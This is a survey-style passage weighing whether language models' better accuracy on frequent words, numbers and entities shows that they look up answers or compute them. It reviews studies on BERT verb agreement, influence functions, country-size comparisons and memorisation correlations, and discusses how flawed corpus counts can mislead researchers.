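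Researchers can also study small models for which they have the complete training text. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models with roughly 125 to 150 million parameters, half trained on 10 million words and half on 100 million. The study sorted nouns and verbs into frequency bands, from words that occur once to words that occur more than 512 times. A larger language model wrote pairs of sentences with words from the same band, such as "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sailing on the sea". Swapping "cat" and "boat" makes both sentences wrong, and a model passes if it gives the correct versions a higher probability.

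They removed any word whose other forms, such as its plural, were much more frequent. To make sure the training text contained enough information to solve each pair, they replaced the target word with an invented one, "blick", in a sentence from that text. They kept the pair only if the larger model could tell from this sentence which of the two new sentences used "blick" correctly.

In the models trained on 10 million words, accuracy on these word meanings was about 32 percentage points lower for the rarest words than for the most frequent ones. In the other models, it was about 29 points lower. For grammatical agreement, the differences were only 13 and 8 points, respectively. Frequency evidently matters more for some kinds of knowledge than for others. Counting errors can't explain this, because the researchers counted in the models' own training text.

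Algayres and colleagues also found that models learned a rare word with a given count better from the larger collection, where it makes up a smaller share of the text. They suggest that these models had learned more from the rest of the text and so could make better use of context. An absolute threshold from one model may therefore not apply to another, even if the counts for both are exact. The counts are of the stored text, so if one model made more passes over it than another, its exposure to every word is higher by the same factor.

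A researcher could use these models to test proxies, because the real counts are known. They could count the same words in another collection of similar size, repeat the analysis, and see how much of the drop in accuracy remains. Models this small also take little compute to retrain, so the researcher could repeat chosen words a set number of times in the training data, which would give a finer test than Kandpal and colleagues' deletion of every relevant document. The errors might be larger or smaller in a web corpus, because the collections contain a lot of transcribed speech, which has fewer rare words than written text.

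## When does a frequency effect show that a model looked up its answer?

Even an accurate count leaves open why a model does better on common items. The conclusion that it looks up its answers rests on three premises:

1. A model that computes its answers does equally well on rare and common items.
2. This model does worse on rare items.
3. A model that doesn't compute an answer must have looked it up.

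Razeghi and colleagues state the first premise in their preprint, writing that a model that has learned to reason should not do significantly worse on problems with less frequent terms. They suggest that GPT-J may be matching patterns from its pretraining data, but they don't draw the full conclusion. Their caution is justified because each premise can be false.

### Applying a rule to a misread word

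A model can follow a correct procedure and still represent rare inputs badly. Suppose a model has stored no products and multiplies perfectly, but misreads a common number 1% of the time and a rare number 20% of the time. It will get 98% of the products of two common numbers right and 64% of the products of two rare ones, a gap of 34 points.

Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, tested this possibility with English subject-verb agreement, as in "the dog barks". An ideal rule-learner would get agreement right for any word it knows, while a lookup table would fail on any subject and verb that never occurred together in its training data. A learner between these two knows the rule but sometimes mistakes a rare plural verb form for a singular one.

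A BERT model trained on Wikipedia chose the wrong form of a missing verb in natural sentences 3.3% of the time when the subject and verb had appeared together in a training sentence, and 8.8% of the time when they had not. A lookup table would have had to guess on the unseen pairs and would have been wrong about half the time, so BERT must have learned something more general than individual pairs.

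Wei and colleagues retrained BERT nine times, with both forms of 60 chosen verbs appearing between 1 and 10,000 times each. Errors fell steadily as the verbs became more frequent. To find out why, they trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell from BERT's internal states whether a subject or verb was singular or plural. The verb probe also made more errors on rare verbs, and the two probes' combined error rate was close to BERT's own. Most of this frequency effect therefore seems to come from BERT misidentifying whether rare verbs are singular or plural, rather than from failing to learn the agreement rule. The evidence is strong because the researchers set the frequencies themselves.

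Another of their results fits lookup better. Wikipedia contains "combat" 102 times as often as "combats", partly because "combat" is also a noun. In nonsense sentences, where meaning gives no help, BERT was wrong 62.5% of the time when the incorrect form was at least 16 times as frequent as the correct one, but only 2.2% of the time when the correct form was that much more frequent. The probe could identify the verb's number equally well whatever the ratio, so BERT had the information it needed but still tended to choose the more common form. The same model on the same task can show one frequency effect that is compatible with computation and another that suggests a habit tied to particular words.

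A similar check is possible in arithmetic. If a model misreads one number and then multiplies correctly, its wrong answer will be a multiple of the other number. GPT-J's answer of 462 for 23 × 18 is a multiple of neither, so misreading a single number can't explain it. One answer is weak evidence, but a researcher could sort all of a model's wrong answers this way.

### Recall without a frequency effect

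The absence of a frequency effect doesn't prove that a model computed its answer, either. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) examines passages that appeared only a few times in training but that Pythia models can still recite. A test made up of such passages would show recall with little or no link to frequency. Frequent text is still usually easier to recall, and *Memory Dial* (2026) cites evidence that this tendency grows with model size.

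A model could also work out an answer from a similar problem it remembers. Someone who remembers that 24 × 18 is 432 can get 25 × 18 by adding 18. A model that did this would do well on rare problems that are close to common ones, so its accuracy wouldn't follow the counts of the problems themselves.

A model could also rely on a procedure that it has seen many times. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for the documents that influenced the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They used influence functions, which estimate, without retraining the model, how its output would change if training had given one document slightly more weight. For each model, they ranked 5 million documents by their influence on the answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions.

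One of the 500 most influential documents contained the answer for 55% of the factual questions put to the smaller model and 30% of those put to the larger model, which got more obscure questions. For the mathematical questions, this fell to 7.4% for the smaller model and zero for the larger one. The influential documents for mathematical questions often showed how to solve the problem, for example with computer code that calculates the slope of a line. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to others with different numbers.

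A model that works like this may do equally well with rare and common numbers but badly with rare procedures. For example, GPT-4 had trouble with the rarer letter shift in McCoy and colleagues' cipher task. A researcher who counted only the words in the coded sentences would have missed that frequency effect.

### Guessing the more famous country

A model can also answer without looking up or computing the answer, for example by picking the more familiar name. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is about 15 times the size of France, but the pretraining corpus of OLMo-2-13B mentions France 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million times, so a model that picks the more familiar name will say France.

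Across 215 countries and territories, the logarithms of frequency and area have a correlation of 0.62. If both follow bell-shaped distributions, always guessing that the more frequent country is larger would be right about 71% of the time. Famous countries are mostly large and obscure ones mostly small, so the guess works about equally well for questions about either. The usual performance gap between the two groups would therefore be close to zero, even though frequency determines every answer.

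Chan and colleagues instead tried to predict each of the model's choices from which country had appeared more often in its training data so far, which came first in the question, and which was actually larger. They treated the strongest predictor as the model's current strategy. They trained models with 163 million parameters on about a billion tokens of ordinary text, mixed with varying amounts of artificial sentences that state the correct comparison.

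| Share of artificial sentences | Strategies, in order |
|---|---|
| None or 0.01% | Frequency, then position |
| 0.1% | Frequency, then position, then real size |
| 1% | Frequency, then real size |

The frequency phase peaked after 200 training steps and faded by 1,000, regardless of how many artificial sentences the data contained. It became much weaker when Chan and colleagues chose ordinary text that mentions all countries about equally often. When they also balanced the artificial sentences, it nearly disappeared, and the models learned the real comparison soonest. This is good evidence that uneven frequency causes the early guessing, although they acknowledge that selecting text to balance the countries also changes its topics.

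Larger models trained on natural text went through the same phases. At its first available checkpoint, OLMo-2 32B relied mainly on frequency in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included eight of the nine that ask for the smaller or earlier item, where the more frequent name is typically wrong, so partial knowledge of the answers is unlikely to explain the pattern. The 32-billion-parameter model eventually compared countries by area with about 85% accuracy. The 1-billion-parameter model never learned to do this and ended at 61%, below what the simple frequency rule would probably achieve.

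Even the correct strategy for comparing two countries by size combines lookup with computation, because a model has to recall both areas and then compare them. In one experiment, Chan and colleagues left a fifth of the country pairs out of the artificial sentences, and the model still learned to choose by real size on those pairs, so it can't have stored only the comparisons it was shown. If such a model does worse with rare countries, it may be recalling their areas badly but comparing them correctly.

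### The same measure on four kinds of task

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, tried to separate recall from other causes by looking at the model's probabilities as well as its accuracy. They tested Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, and counted in the Pile, so they had no need of a proxy corpus. For one task they added two OLMo models and their corpus, Dolma. The method has three steps:

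1. Pair short phrases from a task's questions with phrases of similar meaning from its answers. In translation, one such pair is "the vote in the" and "la votación en el".
2. Count the documents that contain both phrases, and divide by the count of the question phrase. The result estimates how strongly the training text links the two.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between these estimates and the probabilities that the model gives to the answer phrases.

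They call this correlation "distributional memorization". Their results depend heavily on the task.

| Task | Correlation | In larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | Above 0.35 | Stronger |
| Exam questions on knowledge (part of MMLU) | Above 0.25 | Weaker |
| Translation (WMT) | Not significant | Not significant |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | Not significant | Not significant |

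Performance generally rose with the counts in all four tasks for models with more than 410 million parameters. Wang and colleagues point out that such a rise could come from recall or from better generalisation with more relevant data. They conclude that factual questions depend more on memorisation, while translation and reasoning depend more on generalisation.

The trivia result is convincing and agrees with the other studies of factual questions. The contrast with translation is less clear. The rise in translation scores comes from comparing only six languages, from Hungarian, with the lowest count, to French, with the highest. Hungarian is also much less like English than French is, so difficulty could explain part of the rise. The correlation compares individual phrases instead of languages, so the two measurements might not agree even if translation relied on recall.

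The word problems provide even less evidence. Pythia models solved under 5% of them, so the researchers had to score how closely the models' reasoning resembled the reference solutions. Finding no correlation in a model that can't do the task is weak evidence about how a capable model does it.

Document counts may also measure exposure better for some tasks than for others. The answer to a trivia question is usually a name, and counting the documents that contain that name captures much of the relevant exposure. Counting the documents that contain a phrase from a word problem captures much less, so the correlation between frequency and accuracy would be weaker for word problems even if models relied on recall just as much.

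Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite the instructions in each prompt to use phrases that were more or less frequent in the training data. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model answered 28.7% of the trivia questions correctly with the more frequent wording and 23.2% with the rarer wording. On word problems, it answered 2.7% correctly with the more frequent wording and 2.8% with the rarer wording. Each comparison uses a single pair of prompts, so the clarity of the instructions could matter as much as their frequency.

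### How a wrong corpus changes the conclusion

The choice of corpus matters for the second premise. Random errors in the counts flatten the slope, so a poor proxy can make a model that relies on recall look as if it computes its answers.

*Memory vs. Context* used one public list of word frequencies, based on web pages, Wikipedia and news, for all 31 of its models. The paper justifies the list as easy to reproduce and as a fair basis for comparing models with open and private training data. The comparison is fair only if the list matches every model's training data equally well. The list would probably match a model trained largely on Chinese text less closely than one trained on English, and the Chinese model would then seem to depend less on frequency.

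A proxy that tracks difficulty can create a frequency effect that training exposure didn't cause. Imagine a model that was trained on every two-digit number equally often but sometimes fails to carry a digit when adding. A researcher counts how often each number appears in a collection of school textbooks, which mostly contain easy sums. The numbers with high counts will be the ones that are easy to add, so the model will do better on them even though they were no more frequent in its training data.

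### "This never appeared in training"

The most direct way to rule out lookup is to show that an answer never appeared in the training text. This claim depends more on searching the right corpus than any other claim about frequency. It is false if even one missed source contains the answer, whereas a slope relating accuracy to frequency can still hold when the counts are off by a factor of three.

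Wei and colleagues could claim that some subject-verb pairs were absent from BERT's training data because they trained the model themselves, on Wikipedia alone. The original BERT also trained on BookCorpus, which is no longer public. If they had tested that model and searched only Wikipedia, some of the pairs they counted as unseen could have appeared in a BookCorpus novel.

Even in the right corpus, a narrow search can miss relevant text. OpenAI argued in its GPT-3 paper that the model wasn't reciting sums, because phrases such as "NUM1 plus NUM2" were rare in its training data. Razeghi and colleagues object that accuracy is related to much simpler patterns, even the frequency of a single number. The search would also miss a sum in a table or a column. Wang and colleagues checked that the Pile shares no runs of 8 or 14 words with their test questions, which excludes copies of the questions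 but not the same facts in other words.

Searching a sample is even riskier. The 5 million documents that Ruis and colleagues ranked contain about 2.5 billion tokens. If the full training data had a trillion tokens, the sample would cover 0.25% of it, and a worked answer that appeared in 100 of the training documents would have a 78% chance of being missing from the sample. Finding no copies in the sample would only make it unlikely that the full data contained more than about 1,200.

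Ruis and colleagues admit that this could reverse their conclusion, since the models might rely on rare documents that the sample missed. They think this is unlikely, partly because the sample contained answers to individual steps for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, and those documents had little influence. This is a good reply for arithmetic but a weaker one for slopes and equations, where they found answers to only three steps. They also didn't examine the data used to fine-tune the models, which could contain worked examples of all these problems.

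### Shallow recall or uneven practice?

Researchers who interpret frequency effects as shallow recall are right that a benchmark full of common numbers and famous people overstates how well a model will handle rarer numbers and lesser-known people, whatever the mechanism. Razeghi and colleagues reasonably want researchers to show that a model is robust to the effects of its pretraining data before claiming that it reasons, though their first premise is too strong.

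Others explain the frequency effect as ordinary learning from uneven data. Wei and colleagues cite research showing that children make fewer mistakes with words they hear often, and few people would conclude from this that children have no grammar. The country comparisons also fit this explanation, because the small models' bias towards frequent names shrank with training, though it never disappeared.

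Part of the disagreement is about terminology. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in language models, says that no clear line separates memorisation from generalisation. But the two explanations can still predict different results. For facts, lookup is the better explanation, since there is nothing to compute and deleting the relevant documents removed many correct answers. For verb agreement, misreading rare words explains most of the effect. The arithmetic results don't yet favour either explanation.

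To help determine whether a small model looks up products, researchers could add thousands of dates, prices and page numbers containing 87, but no arithmetic problems, to its training text. Its accuracy on 87 × 47 should improve if it had been failing because it represented 87 poorly, but should stay the same if it had been looking up products.
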